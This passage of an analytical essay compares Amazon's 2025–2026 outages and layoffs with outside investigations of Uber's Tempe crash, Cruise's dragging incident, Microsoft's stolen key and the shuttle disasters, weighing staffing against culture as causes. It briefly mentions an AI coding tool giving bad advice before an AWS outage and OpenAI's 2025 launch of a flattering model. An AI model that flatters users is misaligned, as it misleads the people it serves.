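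The public argument was therefore mostly about whether AI was to blame. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, cited the outages as a reminder that even the biggest organizations can make mistakes when they deploy AI. Neither of Amazon's two blog posts mentions layoffs, workload or experience.

### The layoffs in date order

| Date | Layoffs | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | More than 27,000 | |
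| Summer 2025 | Hundreds at AWS | |
| 19–20 October 2025 | | AWS, Northern Virginia |
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 corporate staff | |
| Mid-December 2025 | | AWS Cost Explorer (Kiro) |
| 28 January 2026 | 16,000 corporate staff | |
| Early March 2026 | | Four incidents on the shopping site |
| July 2026 | An undisclosed number in the division for artificial general intelligence | |
| October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000, mainly in the stores division | |
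| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources | |

The 14,000 cuts can't have contributed to the October outage, since Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon notified people on 28 October, eight days after the outage ended. By Roytburg's dates, the 27,000 earlier layoffs had ended almost two years before the outage. They could still have contributed, because a company may not miss an expert until a rare failure occurs. The summer cuts that Futurism (2025) mentions were closer in time and in AWS itself, though much smaller. Resignations, an important part of Quinn's argument, aren't in the table.

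The Kiro incident happened about seven weeks after the October layoffs. According to Roytburg, the layoffs mostly affected middle managers, so the cuts might have weakened supervision more than technical knowledge. DW reports that Amazon gave most of the affected workers 90 days to look for another job inside the company, so many may still have been employees in mid-December, although they may have stopped doing their old work.

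Amazon cut jobs on 28 January (Hallam, 2026, *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*), and its shopping site's worst outage came 36 days later. Of the three cases, this one's timing best fits the staffing explanation. But engineers were also using more AI, and the two changes were connected. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people. He later attributed the October cuts to culture, saying Amazon had grown too fast during the pandemic and needed to be lean. If a smaller team relies on an AI tool to keep up and the tool gives bad advice, it makes little sense to ask whether AI or staffing was the real cause.

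### What else would be true if staffing were the cause

If Amazon had lost too much experience, its engineers would probably take longer to diagnose faults, would more often change systems they didn't know well, and would find more systems without an owner. Outsiders can learn a little about diagnosis times from AWS's summaries, but almost nothing about how well engineers knew the systems they changed or how many systems lacked an owner.

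The best public clue is the outdated wiki mentioned in Amazon's own rebuttal. An engineer who knew the system well would have been less likely to need the AI tool's advice and more likely to notice that it was wrong. The wiki may have gone out of date because the person who maintained it had left. But documentation also goes out of date at companies where nobody leaves, and even an engineer with ten years at Amazon may have to look up how another team's system works. Amazon could settle the matter by checking how long the engineer had worked on the system, who had last updated the page, and whether that person was still there.

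PC Gamer quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily work "untenable" and said that problems were piling up while executives pointed to "some bigger AI picture". This is direct evidence that at least one experienced employee felt overloaded, but they don't connect the workload with a particular outage.

Counting outages would not help much, because some have nothing to do with staffing or AI tools. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes an AWS disruption in the Middle East that drone strikes caused in March. Studies of other companies have linked employee departures with software defects, but they can't establish what happened at Amazon.

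### The reported rule on senior approval

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that a new Amazon rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Amazon did tighten its procedures, according to internal documents. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary measures meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes in about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. The published accounts don't show whether these measures applied to every change, with or without AI. If they did, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more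 approvals.

If the reported rule existed, it implies that Amazon saw inexperience as a danger, because a company would distinguish between junior and senior engineers only if it expected the senior ones to catch mistakes that the others miss. The rule wouldn't show that experienced people had left. AI tools let junior engineers produce more code, so a company might want more senior review even if it had lost nobody.

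Seniority is also an imperfect substitute for knowing the system. A senior engineer who joined a team last month may judge a change less well than a junior engineer who has worked on the system for two years.

The rule would also give senior engineers more work. PC Gamer raised this objection, noting that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. If these engineers were already overloaded, they might approve changes after a quick look, and the rule would add little protection. Amazon could reduce this risk by giving them fewer other duties, but none of the reported measures does so.

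*Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the layoffs of October 2026 included retail engineering teams. Studying the effects of these cuts would be a better way for Amazon to test the staffing explanation than arguing about the earlier outages. It could compare teams that lost many engineers with similar teams that lost few, counting serious incidents per thousand software changes in each group before and after the cuts. A larger increase in the teams that lost more people would support the critics, if both groups had adopted AI tools at about the same pace.

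## What outside investigators found at Uber, Cruise and Microsoft

Only Amazon has the records that could confirm or rule out a staffing explanation for its outages. Outside investigators examined internal evidence at Uber (a federal safety board), Cruise (a law firm) and Microsoft (a government panel), and published their conclusions. All three named organizational causes, which at Uber included a cut in the number of people doing the work.

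### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline exact to a fraction of a second.

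The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

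An engineer could have written an accurate technical postmortem from these facts and sensibly recommended that the system keep the tracking record, allow for jaywalkers, and brake even when a collision is certain. Uber later made all three changes. But the NTSB also asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. So an outside review can still put an individual's error first. The NTSB then listed contributing factors at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It called all three a consequence of the company's "inadequate safety culture". It also listed the pedestrian's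 decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

The staffing cut is in the NTSB's detailed findings but not in that summary. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs about five months before the crash. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the cut gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

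Few people would stream a television show throughout a 39-minute drive with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB similarly described the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities. A second operator might still have missed the pedestrian, since their job was to work on a laptop.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, then fired nine and retrained nine, so the checks worked when someone did them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator involved in the crash before it happened.

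The NTSB also ruled out several explanations, including inexperience and fatigue. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and her schedule had left enough time for sleep. Companies seldom rule out explanations in their own write-ups. Without these findings, an outsider could easily have wrongly guessed that the operator was new or exhausted.

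### What the NTSB can demand

Federal law lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a court to enforce its subpoenas. Uber supplied comprehensive data from the car, including video of the operator. Investigators also interviewed the operator, her supervisor and some of her colleagues. A company has less reason to refuse such requests when it knows investigators can compel it to comply.

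The NTSB can also make companies and agencies with relevant technical knowledge parties to an investigation. Parties help gather facts, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the cause. NTSB rules bar parties from sending lawyers or insurers as representatives. The parties in Tempe were Uber's self-driving unit, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transportation department. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movements. The NTSB listed Arizona's transportation department among the contributing factors, even though the department had helped with the investigation.

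Investigators had several sources, so they could check the operator's account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and streaming records showed that a programme had been playing throughout the drive. The NTSB got the streaming records from the Tempe police, so it also benefited from another agency's powers.

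The law gives companies some protection in return. No one may use an NTSB report as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident, and the NTSB does not assign legal fault. Companies therefore have less reason to keep quiet about management, although plaintiffs can still look for the same facts themselves. When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it had no subpoena power and could not offer this kind of legal protection.

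### Cruise's first statements and the report it commissioned

By October 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a Nissan driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped for an instant, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging.

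Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the report with California's utilities regulator on 25 January, after a judge ordered the company to attach a copy to an upcoming motion (Cruise, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's misleading public statement began as an honest mistake. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a line saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian. The team didn't yet know that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on Slack that the car had moved again, and by 7 a.m. senior leaders had discussed it. They decided not to correct the public account, partly because they feared another round of bad press. Staff kept giving reporters the false line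 that afternoon, and several outlets published it. Cruise removed it from its notes for reporters on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

Cruise's staff planned to tell regulators about the dragging by playing a video and waiting for questions. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned what the regulators might have missed.

The written reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging for a more ordinary reason. Cruise had put a paralegal in charge of them, and he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian, and one replied "Unfortunately no". The colleague was referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, but the paralegal thought the reply covered both and reported that there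 were no updates. Cruise's procedure did not require a lawyer to check his decision.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the failures to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, a misunderstanding of what the company owed regulators and the public, and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It wrote that there had been "no captain of the ship" and cited giving a paralegal this responsibility with little legal oversight as one example of weak management. These findings are much more critical of managers than anything Anthropic, xAI or Amazon published about its own.

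However, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), Cruise and two GM companies were the firm's clients, and Cruise paid for the report. Welch also reported that GM hoped admitting poor leadership would help get the cars back on the road. Much of Cruise's senior leadership had already left when the report came out, so blaming leaders was easier than usual and may even have helped the new management. The firm's findings contain no criticism of GM.

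The firm also concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That mattered legally because the Justice Department was investigating Cruise, as the firm's report disclosed (Liedtke, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion, although the firm had described its review as unfinished and open to revision.

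### The question that neither Cruise investigation covered

Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators, other officials and the press. Exponent, an engineering firm, examined the technical cause. It found that the car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side collision, after which the car was meant to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mislabelled lane edge on the car's map contributed by keeping the software from detecting that the car was already in an acceptable place to stop.

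Exponent also calculated that the first impact "may not have been avoidable". Cruise was more definite in the statement accompanying the report's release, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

Quinn Emanuel left the evaluation of Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but its scope excluded the company's overall safety systems and culture. Both firms stated these limits, but neither examined whether Cruise's organization had contributed to the dragging itself. An investigator with a wider scope could have asked how Cruise checked its maps, or who had approved the rule for side collisions.

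Such an investigator could also have assessed a decision that Quinn Emanuel only described. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data didn't justify doing so. The chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare combination of events.

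### Microsoft's stolen key, in two accounts

In the Microsoft case, which did not involve AI, the company and an outside body both wrote about the incident. In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, which let them forge tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for government email too. The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft.

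Microsoft published its explanation in September 2023 as *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. A system that held the key crashed in April 2021, and a race condition, a kind of timing fault, let the key into a snapshot of the crashed system. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the hackers could have found it through an engineer's account they had broken into. Microsoft said it had no logs to prove the theft but considered this the most probable route. It also said it had corrected the faults.

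The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, in 2022. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) blamed a "cascade of avoidable errors" and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. One finding concerned a decision about priorities, Microsoft's choice in 2021 to stop replacing its consumer signing keys after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, so a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

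The board's questions also showed that Microsoft's technical account was unsupported, because the company had never found a snapshot that contained the key. Microsoft acknowledged to the board in November 2023 that its post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work. Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. The board therefore improved on Microsoft's self-review by adding an organizational explanation and getting the company to withdraw the technical one.

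The board had no subpoena power and depended on Microsoft's cooperation, which the board said it received in full. It also depended on the government to keep it running. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese hackers' intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Turnover, tenure and workload

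Even with this access, the investigators wrote little about turnover or how long managers had been in their jobs. In Tempe, the NTSB reconstructed the operator's sleep and travel over several days but published nothing comparable about the supervisors who rarely watched the recordings. It did report that Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, or about 16 operators each. That may have been too many to monitor properly, or the supervisors may have had time and never been told to watch. The NTSB treated the lack of checks as a failure of oversight without saying which explanation was right.

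At Cruise, a possible staffing cause appears in the details but not in the findings. The employee who had set up the system for reporting to the federal regulator was on holiday when the accident happened, and later told Quinn Emanuel that the reports should have included the dragging. A company that depends on one person's knowledge is vulnerable whenever that person is away, and more so if they leave.

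Cruise's layoffs also weakened the investigation. The company cut 24% of its staff on 14 December, while the lawyers were still investigating. Four contractors who had been at the scene never gave interviews, some because they declined after losing their jobs. Quinn Emanuel didn't learn until after the layoffs that, according to a colleague's notes, two remote operators had seen the car move after the impact. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The firm considered the missing interviews inessential, given its other evidence. But a company that lays people off soon after an incident may lose the witnesses who could explain what the work was like.

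The Microsoft panel came closest to addressing staffing when it criticized how the company integrated businesses it had bought. The hackers had compromised the laptop of an engineer from a recently acquired company, and Microsoft failed to detect this before connecting the laptop to its network in 2021. Microsoft suspected that the compromise was linked to the stolen key but had no specific evidence. The panel did not list turnover or inexperience among its reasons for judging Microsoft's culture inadequate.

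### Is "inadequate culture" a verdict of hindsight?

Critics can object that investigators who know a disaster happened will find a bad culture wherever they look. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". It would have looked less predictable to an Uber manager in February 2018. The company's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents across all its test locations, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

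One way to test the objection is to ask what an inspector could have found before the failure, without knowing that it would happen.

| Verdict | Evidence that did not depend on the outcome | Weakness in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Uber had an inadequate safety culture | No safety division or formal safety plan; rules on phones and drug tests that Uber seldom enforced; one operator per car when others used two | Some of the lapses played no part in the crash |
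| Cruise had poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators | Messages that staff wrote before they knew how regulators would react | The firm chose the messages from a very large collection |
| Microsoft had an inadequate security culture | Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys; rivals had stronger safeguards | Nobody knows how the hackers got the key |

Uber's drug-testing policy illustrates the weakness in the first row. Uber never tested the operator, even after the crash, when its own rules required a test. The NTSB cited this as evidence of a poor safety culture, but it also found that impairment was not a factor, so the lapse doesn't help explain the woman's death. Investigators who looked this closely at a company with no crashes might find similar lapses. Uber's failure to review its camera recordings is better evidence, because regular checks could have caught an operator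 who watched television at work.

The evidence against Cruise is less vulnerable to hindsight because people recorded their views at the time, so the investigators did not have to infer them from the result. While preparing to meet the federal regulator on 3 October, a company lawyer described the car's movement after the impact as the "biggest issue candidly". The night before, a senior manager had written of being attacked by "media and enemies".

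Luu, a commentator on the technology industry, raises a different objection in notes on the Cruise report. He argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them would have been. If he is right, Quinn Emanuel held Cruise to the standards of a safety-critical industry, which is reasonable for a company that runs cars on public roads. But in that case, Cruise's attitudes alone can't explain why it got into trouble when other companies with the same attitudes did not.

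## How the Columbia investigation made organization a cause

The investigators at Uber, Cruise and Microsoft criticized management and culture but wrote little about turnover or experience. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, covered the shrinking of the workforce in detail. Its report called the management of the shuttle programme "as much a cause of the accident as the foam" that struck the shuttle's wing. The board could argue this partly because of research on the earlier loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

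### Challenger and the Rogers Commission

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The commission found that hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

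The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that the commission had also named organizational causes in 1986. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. NASA had required Thiokol to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. The safety system had been "silent", and a rising flight rate had cut training time and caused a shortage of spare parts.

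The commission mostly blamed the launch decision on poor judgement and communication. It thought the people who decided would probably not have launched if they "had known all the facts". Others believed that managers knew the danger and broke safety rules to stay on schedule.

### How Vaughan explained Challenger

Sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the harsher explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalls that her own early mistakes led her to find mistakes in the documentary record. Some of what looked like rule-breaking was normal procedure at NASA. For example, NASA routinely granted "waivers" for critical parts that it couldn't redesign or replace, though the word sounds like permission to ignore a rule. By 2003 the shuttle had more than 3,200 waivers.

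Under the original design, the seals should not have eroded. When engineers first found damage, they analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle keep flying. That set a precedent. The next time seals came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as expected, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment. They gradually accepted worse damage. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas got past the main seal and reached the backup. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida, so the work had low priority. A year later, they still had no test results to show the managers.

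Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She explained in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders consider deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". NASA's engineers assessed the damage one flight at a time, and most thought the risk was acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but that comparison depends on hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal.

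Vaughan used two more terms to explain why nobody interrupted the process:

- The culture of production was the set of habits that made cost and schedule part of everyone's idea of good work. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) lists businesslike efficiency, production pressure, loyalty to the hierarchy and rule-following. With such habits, managers don't have to tell anyone to cut corners.
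- Structural secrecy means that an organization's structure keeps people from seeing information that somebody in it has. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of the book, mentions knowledge scattered among silos. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen. Engineers shorten their findings for each level of management, and their doubts can disappear along the way.

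In *Rational choice, situated action and the social control of organizations*, Vaughan concluded that threats of punishment are a poor way to prevent such decisions, because people who think they are behaving acceptably don't expect to be punished.

### Columbia and the foam

*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.9 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board found that NASA had come to accept foam losses much as it had accepted damaged seals.

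| | Challenger's seals | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Design requirement | The seals would not erode | The tank would not shed debris |
| Why NASA kept flying | Engineers expected the backup seal to hold | Managers regarded damaged tiles as a maintenance problem |
| A late warning | Gas reached the backup seal in January 1985 | Foam damaged a booster in October 2002 |
| NASA's response | It put off tests of the cold, and closed the seal problem in its tracking system in the month before the launch | It gave the event a lower status than earlier losses of the same kind, and set a deadline that slipped until after *Columbia*'s launch |

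Engineers had documented their growing concern about the seals, but the board found no similar record for the foam. NASA had expected from the start to replace damaged tiles and had budgeted for it, so foam damage looked ordinary even earlier than seal damage had.

NASA had once been more cautious about debris. When debris hit the shuttle *Atlantis* in December 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. *Columbia* had no arm on its last flight. Engineers wanted pictures taken of the shuttle in orbit, but managers declined to request them. The board saw the contrast as a sign that the programme had lost its institutional memory. Such a loss can result from staff turnover, but also from 14 years of safe landings.

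### Workforce cuts and contracting-out

The board published detailed staffing figures for the shuttle programme, which few company reviews do.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| of whom at headquarters | 120 | 20 | 12 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 19,476 | 17,462 |

The shuttle programme's total workforce fell by 42%, and NASA's own staff on the programme by 55%. Over roughly the same period, the programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power. NASA paid people to leave and froze hiring for most of the 1990s, so it had few young engineers to replace those who left.

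NASA had reviews that supported these cuts. An outside review in 1994 found that the early ones came mainly from greater efficiency. NASA's own review then concluded that another 5,900 jobs could go without compromising safety. In 1995 an advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The board rejected that description because it considered the shuttle still experimental.

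Following that committee's advice, NASA hired United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace companies, to run much of the shuttle's daily operation from 1996. NASA kept responsibility for safety but moved from inspecting the work to monitoring the contractor, and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspections. José Garcia, a senior NASA engineer, had written to President Clinton to object. NASA had long used two engineering teams, one from the government and one from a contractor, to catch each other's mistakes, and Garcia thought removing this check would affect safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that experienced engineers had changed jobs because of the new contract and less experienced ones had filled management posts.

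A team that NASA asked in 1999 to examine the shuttle warned that some technical areas were "one-deep". By early 2000 NASA itself had decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and announced it would hire several hundred people.

The evidence that staffing contributed to the accident is weaker than these figures suggest. About 84% of the cuts came before the end of 1997, more than five years before *Columbia*'s last flight. The board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself added technical risk. It said there was "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety, though it concluded that the programme was operating too close to its limits. Its formal statement of the organizational causes lists resource constraints and schedule pressure, but not workforce cuts or turnover.

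The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that cuts and outsourcing had removed layers of experienced people who might have questioned a bad decision. The argument doesn't depend on showing that a particular engineer would have saved *Columbia*, which makes it plausible but hard to test. Critics of Amazon's layoffs have made a similar argument with much less access to records.

### The deadline of 19 February 2004

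The board had more direct evidence of schedule pressure. In 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House told NASA to prove that it could manage the project before asking to expand it. NASA chose 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the station. The date was realistic at first, but delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the Node 2 launch date.

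*Columbia*'s last mission didn't go to the station, but NASA planned to refit the shuttle afterwards for a station flight. The manager who chaired the mission's management team was also preparing the next launch, and she asked about the foam mostly because it might delay that launch. After rereading NASA's argument for continuing to fly after the October foam strike, she wrote to a colleague that it "was lousy then and still is".

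Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, while engineers and other staff said there was. The board sided with the staff but wrote only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" how managers handled the foam. Some effects were easier to establish. Seven flight controllers worked on *Columbia*'s last mission without current certification because managers had either postponed renewing it or been too busy to notice that it had lapsed.

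### Why the board could go further

The full report, Gehman, Barry and colleagues' *Columbia accident investigation board report, Volume 1* (2003), took nearly seven months and involved 13 board members and about 120 investigators. By comparison, METR and Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI for six days. One board member, the former astronaut Sally Ride, had also served on the Rogers Commission, and she heard "echoes" of *Challenger* in the evidence.

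NASA set up the board but later revised the board's charter to make it more independent. The board also had a broad scope. Members of Congress had told it that the country needed an examination of the whole human spaceflight programme, not just the physical fault. The board could therefore criticize the White House and Congress for the budgets they had set, and it did. Investigators also read more than 50 earlier reports on the shuttle and consulted researchers who study accidents.

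Vaughan testified on 23 April 2003 that the problems behind *Challenger* "have not been fixed", UPI reported. She joined the board's research staff, and she lists herself as the author of chapter 8, which compares the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), her essay on the investigation, she says analogy carried her theory from sociology into public policy.

Her role helps explain why the chapter is so clear, but it also weakens the chapter as independent support for her theory. Months before the board finished, she had told it that *Columbia* resembled *Challenger*, and she then wrote the chapter that reached the same conclusion. The chapter's evidence, including the changing classifications of foam and the countdown to Node 2, doesn't depend on her theory.

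### Turner, Perrow and the question of power

Before Vaughan, the sociologist Barry Turner had described the incubation period of a disaster in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). During this period, events that contradict people's beliefs about danger build up, and nobody notices or understands them. The first known loss of foam from the same part of the tank was in June 1983, so *Columbia*'s incubation period lasted almost 20 years. A long incubation period gives people many chances to intervene, but after many safe flights they can come to believe that they don't need to.

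Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if people run them well. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. The AWS outage of October 2025 has both features on a small scale, since two copies of a program interfered with each other and other systems then failed in turn. The board accepted Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection also add complexity. But it didn't want NASA to believe that accidents were inevitable, because managers might use that belief to excuse risks they could prevent.

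Perrow didn't consider *Challenger* a normal accident, because engineers had foreseen the danger and objected. In the 1999 edition of his book, he complained that cultural explanations can hide the use of power.

Perrow and Vaughan agreed that production pressure mattered but disagreed about how. Vaughan thought it shaped what managers believed, so they launched sincerely thinking the risk was acceptable. Perrow thought the managers wanted to launch and had the power to override the people who objected. Replacing the managers would change little if Vaughan is right, because their successors would learn the same habits. Perrow's view implies that the first remedy is to give engineers a veto.

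Vaughan has good evidence that people followed NASA's procedures for years, but that doesn't prove good faith, since a manager can also use procedures as cover. Perrow's best evidence comes from the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers advised against it and their managers gave in. Perhaps Vaughan is right about the years in which NASA accepted damaged seals, and Perrow is right about the final decision. OpenAI's 2025 launch of its flattering model seems closer to Perrow's account, because the testers were uneasy but had no power to stop it.

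### Has organizational explanation gone too far?

James Reason did as much as anyone to direct investigators towards management, but he later warned that they might have gone too far in pursuing causes remote from an accident in time and place. His Swiss cheese model had become so familiar that Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) could call a seminar paper on human factors in transport investigation *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*

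Strong arguments support his worry. A condition that is always present can't by itself explain why an accident happened on one day and not another. The shuttle completed 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and *Columbia*'s last launch, most of them under the same tight budgets and with a shrinking workforce. Every large organization also has departures, deadlines and arguments over money, so an investigator who expects to find a weakness at every level will find one.

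The search for organizational causes also has no obvious stopping point. The causes the board identified go back to compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved in 1972, and include the lack of an agreed national vision for spaceflight. No manager at NASA could have corrected either. If Congress, the White House and 30 years of history all share the blame, the people who declined to get pictures of the wing may seem hardly responsible. The board anticipated this and wrote that individuals remain accountable for their actions.

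Supporters of organizational explanations can reply that a constant condition may make accidents more frequent, even if it can't explain their timing. The two shuttle losses are the best evidence for this. After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and the new joint didn't cause another disaster. But NASA didn't change how it judged warnings. It went on accepting repeated damage elsewhere, and a different part caused the loss of *Columbia*.

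Some of the warnings were also written before the accident, without hindsight. The 1999 team had criticized NASA for cutting staff and for accepting risks because earlier flights had succeeded. However, a safety panel had concluded in 1996 that the new contract wasn't creating unacceptable risks. With more than 50 reports to choose from, people can easily pick the ones that later seemed to have predicted the accident.

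The best protection against far-fetched causes is a clear standard of proof, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has published one. Its framework for analysing accidents separates factors that contributed to an accident from "safety issues", so investigators can report a weakness in an organization without claiming that it helped cause the accident. *Defensible Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that lawyers for Australia's aviation regulator accused the ATSB's investigators of unintentional bias at an inquest into a 2005 air crash in Queensland, but that the coroner commended the framework, with a few exceptions.

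Some critics make the opposite complaint about the ATSB, that it spends too much time on the details of an incident and too little on people and wider influences. In *Human factors are not sidelined*, Mitchell (2026), who heads the agency, calls that view misplaced, after more than 300 reports in five years.

### What NASA changed

The organizational remedies that followed *Challenger* didn't last. NASA moved control of the shuttle to its headquarters and created a safety office there, though without the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA began trying to cut the shuttle's costs by 3 to 5% a year, partly because some people thought it had overreacted to the commission. In 1996 it moved control back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, warned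 that this would bring back the flawed structure of 1986, and he resigned. NASA kept the redesigned booster joint throughout. An organization can undo a change in reporting lines far more easily than a change in hardware, and the people who remember the reason for it may have left.

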